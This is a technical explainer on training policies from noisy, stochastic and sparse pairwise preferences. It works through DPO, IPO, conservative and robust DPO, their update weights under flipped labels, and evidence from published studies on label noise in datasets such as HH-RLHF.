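# Updating a policy from noisy, stochastic and sparse pairwise preferences: stability and sample efficiency

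## How does a policy learn from pairwise preferences, and why are the labels uncertain?

Preference-based training adjusts a machine-learning system using judgements that one of its outputs is better than another. Developers use it when nobody can write down a formula for quality, for instance to make a chatbot's answers more helpful or to teach a robot a movement that people can recognise. The training changes a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs given an input. For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is an answer. A robot controller picks an action at every moment, and people usually compare two recorded stretches of movement. A pairwise preference is a label that records which of two outputs for the same input somebody preferred. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard stage in building chat assistants.

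Preference labels are easy to give but hard to trust, because two careful people often choose differently and the same person may choose differently on another day. Most pairs also get only one label, which nobody checks. How much this harms the policy depends on how the training method uses the labels.

### From a reward to a change in the policy

Suppose a prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the policy has only two possible answers. Answer A is to treat the stain with salt and cold water, and answer B is to take the shirt to a cleaner. The policy gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6.

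If every answer y to a prompt x had a known reward r(x, y), the aim would be to raise the expected reward J. A policy gradient is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters so that J rises fastest. Nobody can differentiate through the act of sampling an answer, because an answer is a string of discrete words, but the likelihood-ratio formula gets round this:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ], where y is a sample from the policy π.

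To train the policy, we sample answers and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. In the example, let a single parameter set the log-odds of A. Then ∇ log π is 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B, and the average gradient is 0.4 × 0.6 × (r_A − r_B), or 0.24 times the difference in reward. The gradient depends only on this difference, which is convenient because a comparison gives no information about absolute rewards.

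Left alone, this gradient drives the probability of the better answer to 1. Trainers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost on the statistical distance between the policy and a reference policy, which is the fixed model that training started from:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ].

The number β sets how strongly the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference policy. Suppose A's reward exceeds B's by 1 and the reference policy gives A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The best policy gives A with probability 0.42 when β = 10, with probability 0.64 when β = 1, and almost always when β = 0.1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the outputs on which the learned reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing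 onto a single high-reward answer.

### From labels to a reward, or straight to a policy

People supply choices and no rewards, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes the probability p that a person prefers the first output to be the logistic function of the reward difference:

p = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

A difference of 1 gives p = 0.73, so about 73 of 100 fair judgements favour answer A and 27 favour B. The logistic curve is a convenient choice. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) allows any non-decreasing function g that satisfies g(u) = 1 − g(−u), which includes the logistic.

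The older way to train a policy from preference labels has two stages. Trainers first fit a reward model by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the dataset, where y_w is the labelled winner and y_l the loser. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward model as typically a transformer with an added output that yields one number. Trainers then run reinforcement learning on the policy, using the reward model's score as the reward and applying the KL penalty. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each step.

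Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues derived it in three steps, and later sections lean on all of them. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution,

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt sum to 1. To see why, note that the objective equals −β KL(π ‖ π_opt) plus a term that does not depend on π, so it peaks where π and π_opt coincide. Next, solve this equation for the reward:

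r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in the difference Z(x) cancels. The last step puts the trained policy π in the place of π_opt and chooses it so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. What remains is the DPO loss, −log σ(z), averaged over the pairs, with the margin

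z = β [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ].

The margin z is β times how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the labelled winner than that of the loser, both measured relative to the reference. The policy starts training identical to the reference, so z = 0 for every pair. At the optimum in the wine-stain example, z is 1 on a pair labelled for A and −1 on a pair labelled for B. These values don't depend on β, because the margin at the optimum equals the labelled winner's reward minus the loser's.

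Chowdhury and colleagues note that the pairs normally come from the reference policy, not the optimal one, so the minimiser of this loss is not strictly a maximum-likelihood estimate of the optimal policy.

### Stochastic, noisy and sparse

Researchers often run three properties of preference data together under the word "noise", and the differences matter for everything that follows.

A label is stochastic when it is sampled from the true preference probabilities for two closely matched answers. The 27 judgements in favour of answer B are therefore valid, and the learner needs them to estimate how close the answers are. The reward difference is the logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. Without those 27 labels, the DPO loss on this pair would keep falling as z grows and would have no minimum at any finite z.

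A label is noisy when an error distorts the true preference. The annotator may have misread the question, clicked the wrong button, or been swayed by a confident tone, so the label is no longer a fair draw from p. A reversed label pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and a single reversed label can't be distinguished from a genuine minority preference.

Sparseness concerns the quantity of labels. Even perfect labels are sparse when they cover few of the outputs a policy could produce, or when a whole trajectory of several hundred robot actions gets one label that doesn't show which action led to it. Sparseness also makes noise and stochasticity hard to tell apart, because the frequency of each choice can be calculated from a thousand independent labels on one pair but not from a single label.

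### Three models of added error

Write q for the probability that the recorded label favours the first output after the errors have done their work. The simplest model flips every label at the same rate ε:

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Chowdhury and colleagues use this version and assume that ε is below one half and known to the learner, though in practice they tune it by cross-validation. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, assume that the labels in a dataset are correct before they flip any, which amounts to setting p to 0 or 1.

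The second model softens the preference. It divides the reward difference by a temperature τ:

q = σ( (r₁ − r₂)/τ ).

A high temperature brings every choice closer to a coin toss, and τ = 1 gives the Bradley–Terry model. Im and Li define such data formally. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) simulate them in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They count as noise any label that contradicts the ranking of a "gold" reward model, even if the label is a fair minority vote.

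Both models treat all pairs alike, apart from the reward difference. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object that mistakes depend on what the annotator is reading, and give each pair its own flip rate:

q = (1 − ε_x)p + ε_x(1 − p).

They model each label in two stages. The true preference follows Bradley–Terry, and the label may then be corrupted. A logistic regression predicts the flip rate ε_x from the two answers' lengths, perplexities (how improbable the text is under the model) and implicit rewards β log(π/π_ref). Each feature enters as its average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the answers doesn't change the predicted flip rate. Gao and colleagues also simulate a reward model's mistakes by adding Gaussian error to each answer's score. This too makes the flip rate depend on the pair, because a small error reverses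 the preference only when the two scores are close.

The table compares uniform flips at ε = 0.1 with softening at τ = 1.29, a temperature picked so that the two agree on the wine-stain pair.

| Reward difference | p, no added error | q, uniform flips | q, softened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

No number of labels on the first pair could show whether softening or flipping produced them. The two differ on easy pairs, where labels become nearly unanimous under softening, but under flipping the share that are correct stays at 1 − ε however obvious the answer is. Wrong labels on obvious pairs are therefore the best sign of true flips.

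### How noisy are real datasets?

Much of the argument concerns HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic built from crowdworkers' choices between two replies from a chat assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time on average. Anthropic had assessed the crowdworkers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, and did not filter them by agreement. OpenAI screened its labellers beforehand, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group 77.3%.

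Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, compared human annotators, two language models and the existing labels on Reddit TL;DR, a collection of forum posts with pairs of summaries. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, on 200 pairs for the humans and 1,000 for the models. Liang and colleagues interpreted this as a noise proportion of roughly 25–45%.

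That inference seems too quick, because it treats every disagreement as an error and assigns all the errors to one party. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two annotators err independently at rate e. They agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so the observed range corresponds to error rates of about 14% to 31%. Annotators can also disagree without any error. If two annotators each draw a label independently from the true preference probability, p = 0.73, they will agree on the wine-stain pair only 61% of the time. Agreement can also hide error, since two people may believe the same confidently stated falsehood.

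Estimates of wrong labels in HH-RLHF mostly run from about 25% to 39%, and each comes from a different procedure. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged their score differences for each pair, labelled winner minus loser. The average was negative for about 25% of pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels. As a check, GPT-4 relabelled the validation set. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, 54.4% of those near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. The procedure therefore finds labels that another judge would reverse, but it can't distinguish mistakes from real minority preferences, because both can produce a negative average.

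Reversing suspect labels is another way to test whether they are wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), flipping the 25% of HH-RLHF labels that a trained model scored negatively raised DPO's win rate against the starting model from 51.0% to 55.7%. On TL;DR, flipping 20% raised it only slightly, from 59.4% to 60.2%. The HH-RLHF gain suggests that many of the flipped labels were wrong, but it could also arise if flipping replaced minority votes with majority ones and the judge shared the majority's taste.

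In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that three members of their laboratory relabelled 160 HH-RLHF pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. By majority vote, they preferred the originally rejected answer in 25% of pairs and found both answers bad in another 25%. Some of the original labels were clearly wrong. In one pair, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities; the chosen reply kept discussing board games, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. With a sample of 160, the first 25% is uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, and the three relabellers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss κ of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The "both are bad" pairs are a separate problem, because the original interface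 forced a choice even where perhaps neither answer was better.

Of these figures, 39% is the weakest measure of label error. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that look doubtful given a model's predictions. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 items in HH-RLHF, where each item is a single response from a pair. Whether a response won depends on the response it was compared with, so a model that sees only one of them will often guess wrong even if every label is right. Cleanlab also flagged 47.8% of SHP, another human preference dataset, but only 3.6% of HelpSteer, where people rated each answer on its own scale. Much of the difference is probably due to the format of the labels.

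Random sampling alone can produce many labels that look like errors. For another purpose, Gao and colleagues raised the temperature of simulated labels until a target share contradicted their gold reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, a temperature of 0.75 gave 25% contradictions and 1.06 gave 30%. A simulated annotator who follows Bradley–Terry exactly, at temperature 1, would therefore contradict the gold ranking on nearly 30% of pairs without making a mistake. This estimate assumes that the gold model's scores are on the Bradley–Terry scale, and many of the pairs were close because they came from one small model. Even so, a 25% contradiction rate alone can't establish that anybody erred. The blunders that Yeh and colleagues found are better evidence of error.

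### Why people disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes behind two datasets with several annotators per pair. Excluding pairs with only ties or slight preferences, annotators took opposite sides on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Answer length contributed to 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an ambiguous prompt to about a fifth. Errors in the answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24% respectively. Most of these disagreements reflect differences in taste. A label from someone who likes short answers is accurate about that person, and is noise only if the trainer wants one reward for everyone.

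*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human preferences on two datasets for a simulated robot hand with a pen contradict the programmed reward in 60% and 55% of cases. The paper treats this as label noise, but purely random labelling would produce 50%. Unless the 60% rate is a sampling accident, it suggests systematic variation, in which people were judging something other than what the reward measures.

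Random error averages out over repeated labels, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much of the inconsistency in human feedback is not random error. They use ratings from 0 to 100, not pairwise choices, from two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which the same person rated identical or very similar items more than once. Such repeats are rare in the more widely used datasets. The same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on 20% of near-duplicate pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm rating of 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

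Ghafouri and colleagues examined the 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the repeated item was identical. They classed 57% as non-attitudes, where the annotator had no opinion to report, and 32% as preferences the annotator formed on the spot from whatever came to mind. These percentages apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to the data as a whole.

The finding most relevant to training is that the more consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did. Dropping the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Symmetric error around a shared opinion would not produce this pattern. Part of the gap may be mechanical, since somebody who rates everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would yield better reward models.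 They also grant that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier than rating, and that clear differences in quality probably draw stable preferences.

Inattention is the obvious alternative explanation, but they reply that the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. Richer noise models, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could also account for the pattern. They accept that such models exist but argue that a response with no opinion behind it should be excluded, whereas one that changes with the wording means the question should be improved. The uniform model cannot represent that difference. With ε below one half, flips leave q on the same side of one half as p, so enough repeated labels recover the right order, though this requires extra comparisons. Collecting more labels with the same wording does not remove a bias tied to that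 wording.

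## What does a wrong label do to a policy update?

DPO training adjusts the policy a little after each batch of labels, without first tallying the labels on each pair. How far one label moves the policy depends on the policy's current margin on that pair.

### The update weight

The DPO loss on one pair is −log σ(z), and its slope with respect to z is −σ(−z). The reference policy is fixed, so only the two log π terms inside z change during training. By the chain rule, a step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

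β σ(−z) [ ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ].

The bracket raises the log-probability of the labelled winner relative to that of the loser. The factor σ(−z) is the update weight and, under the Bradley–Terry model, also the probability that the policy's current margins give to the opposite label. Training starts at z = 0, so every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight then decreases for pairs that the policy orders as labelled and increases for pairs that it orders the other way. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of the method without this weight can cause a language model to degenerate.

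Concentrating on the policy's errors is sensible when the labels are right, but a wrong label gets the most weight where the policy is already right. Suppose the policy has a margin of 3 in favour of the better answer. A correct label on that pair has a weight of 0.047. If the annotator clicks the wrong button, the winner and loser swap, so the margin becomes −3 and the weight becomes 0.953. The wrong label therefore pushes the policy about twenty times as hard as the correct one, in the opposite direction. For a margin of z, this ratio is e^z. If 10% of labels are wrong and every pair has a margin of 3, the wrong labels carry 69% of the total weight.

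### Averaging over many labels

Now suppose that many people label the same pair, and that a share q of the recorded labels favours the first output. Leaving out the common factor β, the average push on the margin is

q σ(−z) − (1 − q) σ(z) = q − σ(z).

The push is zero when σ(z) = q, or equivalently when z = log( q/(1 − q) ), the log-odds of the recorded labels. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that, if the margins can take any form, the average logistic loss is lowest exactly when every margin equals the log-odds of its recorded labels.

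If everyone shares a preference, so that p = 1, and no labels are flipped, the push is positive at every margin and the margin never settles. With ε = 0.1, it settles at ln 9, or about 2.2, where nine correct labels with a weight of 0.1 each balance one wrong label with a weight of 0.9. A real 90% preference without flips leads to the same margin. If p = 0.9 and annotators flip 20% of labels, q = 0.74 and the margin settles at 1.05 instead of 2.2.

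In the wine-stain example, label flips at rate ε = 0.2 reduce the margin from 1 to 0.57. With β = 1, the policy then gives answer A a probability of 0.54, instead of the 0.64 it would give with clean labels. Clean labels and β = 1.76 would have produced the same policy, so on this pair the flips act as a stronger KL penalty. This equivalence is only approximate across pairs, because obvious pairs lose a larger share of their margin than close pairs, which keep a fraction 1 − 2ε. No margin can settle above log( (1 − ε)/ε ), which is 1.39 at ε = 0.2.

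The margin keeps its sign, since q stays on the same side of one half as p. But a positive margin only means that training has raised the probability of A relative to B compared with the reference policy, and Wills and colleagues stress that this doesn't make A the more probable answer. At ε = 0.3 the wine-stain margin is still positive, at 0.37, but the policy gives A a probability of 0.49, so it still favours B, as the reference policy did.

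### When some kinds of pair attract more flips

This fairly mild picture assumes that every pair has the same flip rate. If annotators choose a fluent false answer over a plainly worded true one 60% of the time, q falls on the wrong side of one half for that pair, and the average update trains the policy toward the false answer.

Unequal flip rates can reverse the order of answers even when every rate is below one half. DPO in effect gives each answer a single score, so the margins around any three answers must sum to zero: z(A, B) + z(B, C) + z(C, A) = 0. The log-odds of the labels need not satisfy this equation. Wills and colleagues show that when the log-odds do not, increasing the model's size cannot remove all of the error.

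Suppose answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators flip no labels when comparing B with C, but A is terse, and they flip 40% of the labels on any pair that includes it. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 58% of those with C, while B beats C 73% of the time. The log-odds are 0.19, 0.31 and 1.00. A single set of rewards could fit all three only if the first and last added up to the second, but they add up to 1.19. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the best DPO fit ranks B above A by a margin of 0.09, even though A won most of its comparisons with both B and C.

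*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the compromise as minimising the average KL divergence between the observed and fitted choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Collecting many more comparisons of A with B would therefore put A back in first place in a Bradley–Terry fit. Uniform flips also disturb the sum, because they shrink large margins more than small ones, but the order stays the same if every pair appears equally often.

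### One label per pair

When a pair has only one label, the recorded share q is 0 or 1, whatever the true p. A larger margin then always lowers the loss, and trainers often use the same labels several times.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one answer wins every recorded comparison, the KL penalty no longer holds the policy near the reference, even though it is still in the derivation of the loss. The Bradley–Terry model fits such a record perfectly only if the reward difference, or margin, z is infinite. The log-probability ratio of the two answers moves by z/β, so no finite β can keep the ratio bounded as z grows without limit, and the best policy for an infinite z gives the losing answer zero probability.

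Unanimous labels are also common when each pair has few labels. With a true preference of 0.8, three independent labels agree 52% of the time. A pair with only one label is always unanimous, and on a fifth of such pairs the label marks the less preferred answer as better.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bandit, a choice among a few fixed actions with no prompt. Theirs has three actions and one label per pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. After 18,000 training steps, repeated with ten random seeds, DPO had put all the probability on a at every β they tried. DPO also drives the probability of an action that never wins to zero. They expect this second case to be more common in real data. If every answer appears in just one pair, for example, half of the answers in the dataset never win.

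A language model can't adjust each response quite as independently as a bandit adjusts each action, because similar pairs share parameters. Ten labels on ten similar prompts therefore act somewhat like ten labels on one pair. Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that either match or contradict a given behaviour, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. Held-out accuracy withstood more flips for the behaviour whose matching and contradicting statements were further apart in the model's internal representation (a distance of 18.3, against 5.1 for the other). Their theory covers only short training, in which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. During this phase z is near zero, so right and wrong labels have nearly equal weights and the majority determines the direction of the update. Wrong labels dominate the gradient only later, after the weights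 on the correct ones have fallen. A large model trained further on the same pairs can then fit the wrong labels one by one.

### A loss with a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the trouble to the log-odds, which go to infinity as a preference becomes certain. Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), uses the preference probability itself. The policy maximises the probability that its output beats one drawn from the distribution that supplied the data, minus the usual KL penalty. They show that a squared loss on single labels achieves this:

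( z/β − 1/(2β) )², which is proportional to (z − ½)².

Every labelled pair now has a target margin of one half. Up to a constant, the update weight is 1 − 2z, where z is the pair's current margin. The weight is zero at the target and negative above it, so training reduces margins that exceed the target.

With two actions, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, IPO gives the winner a probability of σ(1/(2β)). That is 0.51 for β = 10 and 0.62 for β = 1, whereas under DPO the probability goes to 1 in both cases. IPO also stayed close to the reference policy in the three-action bandit when β was large. When β is small, however, IPO's target can be far from the reference policy even though it is finite. At β = 0.1 the winner's probability is 0.993, so one wrong label on an isolated pair would make the worse answer almost certain.

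Averaging over flipped labels is simpler than it was for DPO. The mean push is

q(1 − 2z) − (1 − q)(1 + 2z) = 2q − 1 − 2z,

which vanishes at z = q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Uniform flips shrink IPO's average target by exactly 1 − 2ε, for close and obvious pairs alike. The table gives the margins at which the two losses settle when each pair has many labels.

| True p | Flip rate ε | Recorded q | DPO margin | IPO margin |
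|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no finite value | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 0.73 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The exact factor carries over to any number of answers. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, write the optimal IPO policy in closed form. In the notation used here it is

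π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( P(y)/β ),

where P(y) is the average probability that y beats an answer drawn from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. Uniform flips turn P(y) into ε + (1 − 2ε)P(y). The added ε is the same for every answer and drops out when the probabilities are normalised. Flipping 20% of the labels therefore has exactly the effect of dividing β by 0.6. Chen and colleagues also prove that IPO keeps the answers in the right order, whatever the sampling distribution, as long as preferences only get stronger between answers further apart in the ranking. Bradley–Terry preferences meet this condition, and they still meet it after uniform flips.

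IPO protects the policy only by limiting how far it moves, which does not make it less sensitive to an individual wrong label. On a flipped pair, IPO's weight is 1 + 2z, which grows without limit as z increases, whereas DPO's weight never exceeds 1. When the policy has reached the target on a pair, a correct label has a weight of 0 and a wrong one has a weight of 2.

### Does IPO cure overfitting?

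The original evidence for IPO came from bandits with three or four actions. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest later test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once the margin reaches 1. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

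All three losses led to over-optimisation, with the win rate rising and then falling as the policy moved further from the reference. IPO over-optimised less than the other two, and at 6.9 billion parameters its win rate showed little or no decline. This partly supports the claim. However, IPO moved the policy less far at the same β, so some of its advantage may come from never reaching the distances at which DPO got worse.

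Memorised labels are a poor explanation for when performance declines. With a weak KL penalty, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data and declined from there. The decline began before any pair had appeared twice, so something other than repeated exposure to wrong labels must be causing it, and a finite target for each pair won't necessarily stop it.

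An appendix to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' paper suggests that the IPO loss can leave part of a policy unconstrained. Suppose the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over three answers, but the data compare only the first two. The loss then constrains only the ratio between those two probabilities, so a policy that gives nearly all its probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged, can have the lowest possible loss. DPO has the same problem. A language model has far more unjudged answers than judged ones, and training can lower the probability of both outputs in a pair while the margin between them improves.

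IPO did poorly in a harder test with deliberately flipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them flipped, and scored the results with the sentiment model that had defined the true preferences. DPO on clean labels scored 0.99. With the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, SLiC 0.94 and IPO 0.85. After 1,000 steps the scores were 0.88, 0.90 and 0.82. IPO was steadier than DPO, which dipped to 0.72 during training, but it finished lowest. At ε = 0.4 IPO's average target is only a fifth of the clean one, so it may have stayed too close to the starting model, and a smaller β might have recovered part of the gap.

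As the flip rate rose in Im and Li's experiments, accuracy fell in much the same way under DPO, IPO and SLiC. One would expect this from short training, since near z = 0 each loss gives right and wrong labels about the same weight.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that losses with a bounded minimiser, such as IPO, sometimes help in practice but do not guarantee against over-optimisation. Chen and colleagues add that IPO can still collapse or oscillate when one round's policy supplies the outputs or the reference for the next. IPO does fix the problem it was designed for, the infinite margin on a pair whose labels all agree, but the wider decline in quality has other causes as well.

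### Stopping early

Trainers can also limit the margins by stopping training early, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention as a way to curb DPO's overfitting. This would have worked in the film-review experiment, where DPO's best score on the flipped labels was 0.93 after 200 steps. The score fell to 0.72 after 400 steps and recovered only to 0.88. With 16 pairs in a batch, the drop came before the end of the first pass, so early stopping seems to help even before any pair is repeated. The table doesn't give the spread between training runs, and part of the dip could be chance.

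Without a known true reward, it is difficult to choose when to stop training. The loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide, although in principle it rises once the margins overshoot the log-odds of the labels. Barla and colleagues trained several models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers from many language models, and compared each checkpoint with the initial model. The win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply, but the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best one. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues likewise found that, among models of one size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted the win rate. Both quantities depend on the probability ratio between two given answers, whereas the win rate depends on the answers the policy generates. A reliable stopping rule therefore needs fresh judgements of generated outputs,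 which also use up labels.

Fitting wrong labels may not always harm an image classifier. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports an experiment with pictures of cats and dogs, plus automobiles whose labels are unpredictable. The larger, deeper networks classified new cats and dogs best after they had memorised every automobile label, and early stopping brought no visible gain. A decline in performance therefore need not come from memorisation. This result transfers poorly to policies, though, because a policy, unlike a classifier with a few fixed classes, can shift probability onto answers that nobody has compared.

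### Training on the share of votes

When several people have judged a pair, a trainer can keep the split instead of reducing it to a majority verdict. If a share s of the votes favours the first output, the soft-label loss is

−s log σ(z) − (1 − s) log σ(−z),

and the push on the margin is s − σ(z). Four votes out of five give a finite target of ln 4, or 1.39. The majority label alone would give none. Training on the five votes as separate examples has the same average gradient, so the benefit comes from keeping the minority vote, and the fractional label is just a compact way to store it.

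Soft labels don't solve the original problem when the vote is unanimous. At p = 0.8, this happens on 52% of pairs with three votes each, 33% with five and 11% with ten. A simple fix is to add one imaginary vote to each side, so that a 5–0 vote becomes 6–1 and the target is ln 6, or 1.79. Label smoothing does something similar for single labels by treating each as slightly uncertain.

Soft labels do not undo flips either. As votes accumulate, the vote share approaches q, not p, so the margin settles at the same shrunken value as before.

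## Which loss functions tolerate randomly flipped labels?

More votes cannot undo the shrinkage that flips cause, but a different loss sometimes can. The easiest case is the one in which annotators flip every label at the same rate ε, whatever the pair. Let z be the policy's margin in favour of the answer that a fair annotator would have chosen. Under DPO, a share 1 − ε of the labels push this margin up with weight σ(−z), and the rest push it down with weight σ(z). The average push is

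(1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z) = σ(−z) − ε.

The expected gradient weight would be σ(−z) with clean labels, and uniform flips subtract the same constant ε from it at every margin. Researchers have tried adding the constant back, choosing a loss whose minimum stays in place when labels are flipped, and including ε in the model of how labels are generated. The oldest proposal instead subtracts ε again.

### Conservative DPO

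Chowdhury and colleagues credit conservative DPO (cDPO) to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. It is label smoothing applied to preferences: the trainer counts each recorded label as right with probability 1 − ε and as reversed with probability ε. Writing ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) for the DPO loss, the conservative loss is

(1 − ε)ℓ(z) + εℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + εz,

since ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z. The extra term works like a tax on the margin, and it lowers the update weight to σ(−z) − ε. The weight reaches zero at z = log( (1 − ε)/ε ), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2, and is negative beyond that. A unanimous pair therefore has a finite target, which DPO does not give it.

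Smoothing does nothing about the bias, however. If a share q of the recorded labels favours the first output, the conservative margin settles where

σ(z) = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q).

Conservative DPO applies the label-flipping formula to labels that annotators have already flipped. Two rounds of flips at ε = 0.2 are equivalent to one round at 0.32. On the wine-stain pair, where clean labels give a margin of 1, DPO settles at 0.57 and conservative DPO at 0.34. Conservative DPO protects against memorising a single label, but it shrinks the margin further.

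### Robust DPO

Chowdhury and colleagues reverse the sign of the second term and rescale. Their robust DPO (rDPO) loss is

[ (1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z) ] / (1 − 2ε) = ℓ(z) − cz, with c = ε/(1 − 2ε).

The tax has become a subsidy, and the update weight is σ(−z) + c. For ε = 0.2 the constant c is 0.33.

The proof that this removes the bias takes a few lines. Let g be β times the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities, better answer minus worse, so that a clean label gives the DPO update σ(−z)g. With probability 1 − ε the annotator leaves the label alone, and the robust update is (σ(−z) + c)g. With probability ε the annotator flips it, which reverses the sign of both z and g, and the update is −(σ(z) + c)g. The average is

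[ (1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z) + (1 − 2ε)c ] g = [ σ(−z) − ε + ε ] g = σ(−z) g,

which is exactly the clean DPO gradient.

The argument holds for any form of policy, and the true preference need not be certain. It applies to whichever label a fair annotator would have given, so genuine minority votes keep their influence and the margin settles at the log-odds of p instead of q. The same construction works for other losses, including IPO's. Applying it to a reward model's loss gives what Chowdhury and colleagues call robust PPO, which fits the reward model with the corrected loss and then runs PPO as usual.

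### What the correction costs

Robust DPO gets the average right by making each individual update noisier. The signed weight on a pair is either σ(−z) + c or −(σ(z) + c), depending on whether the annotator flipped the label. These two values differ by 1 + 2c, which equals 1/(1 − 2ε), so the variance of the weight is

ε(1 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)².

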